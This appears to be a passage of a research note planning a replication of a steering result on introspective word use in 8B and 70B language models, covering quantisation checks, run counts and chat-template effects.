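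Running the 50 saved replies through the 16-bit model and measuring the activations again is a first check that takes little compute. The text and its word counts stay the same, so only the measurements can change. If the correlation fell from 0.44 to near zero, rounding in the early layers would have produced the original correlation. If it stayed the same, the measurement would be sound, but rounding could still have influenced what the model wrote. Testing that requires new replies from the 16-bit model.

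The 8B model is the natural place to start checking the steering result, because its 16-bit weights fit easily on a single H100 processor. The 70B model needs about 10 gigabytes for the attention cache of a 32,000-token reply, on top of its weights, so two H100s could handle only one such reply at a time.

Scores in the 70B batch had a standard deviation of about 4.4 marker words between runs. Repeating all 200 runs at 16 bits would measure the difference between the 4-bit and 16-bit effects to within about 1.7 words either way (95% interval). That is precise enough to show whether a three-word effect has vanished, but not whether it has stayed the same. Showing that the two effects differ by less than one word would take about 660 runs in each of the four conditions.

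The rerun should use the crossed design, in which the 16-bit model receives both the 4-bit vector and a newly extracted one. If the steering effect were near zero with both vectors, and the interval excluded an effect of two or three words, the published effect would be specific to the quantised model.

The chat template has to stay the same throughout. *As a Language Model* (2026) reports that phrases such as "I feel" are most common without the template and almost disappear with it. Adding a direction to the activations of a model without the template reproduces the template's effect. Dadfar's paper doesn't specify the template, so a rerun with different formatting could change the number of introspective words for reasons unrelated to precision. Comparing the "glint" vector with the template direction would also be useful. If they overlap strongly, steering may simply weaken the model's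 tendency to disclaim inner experience.
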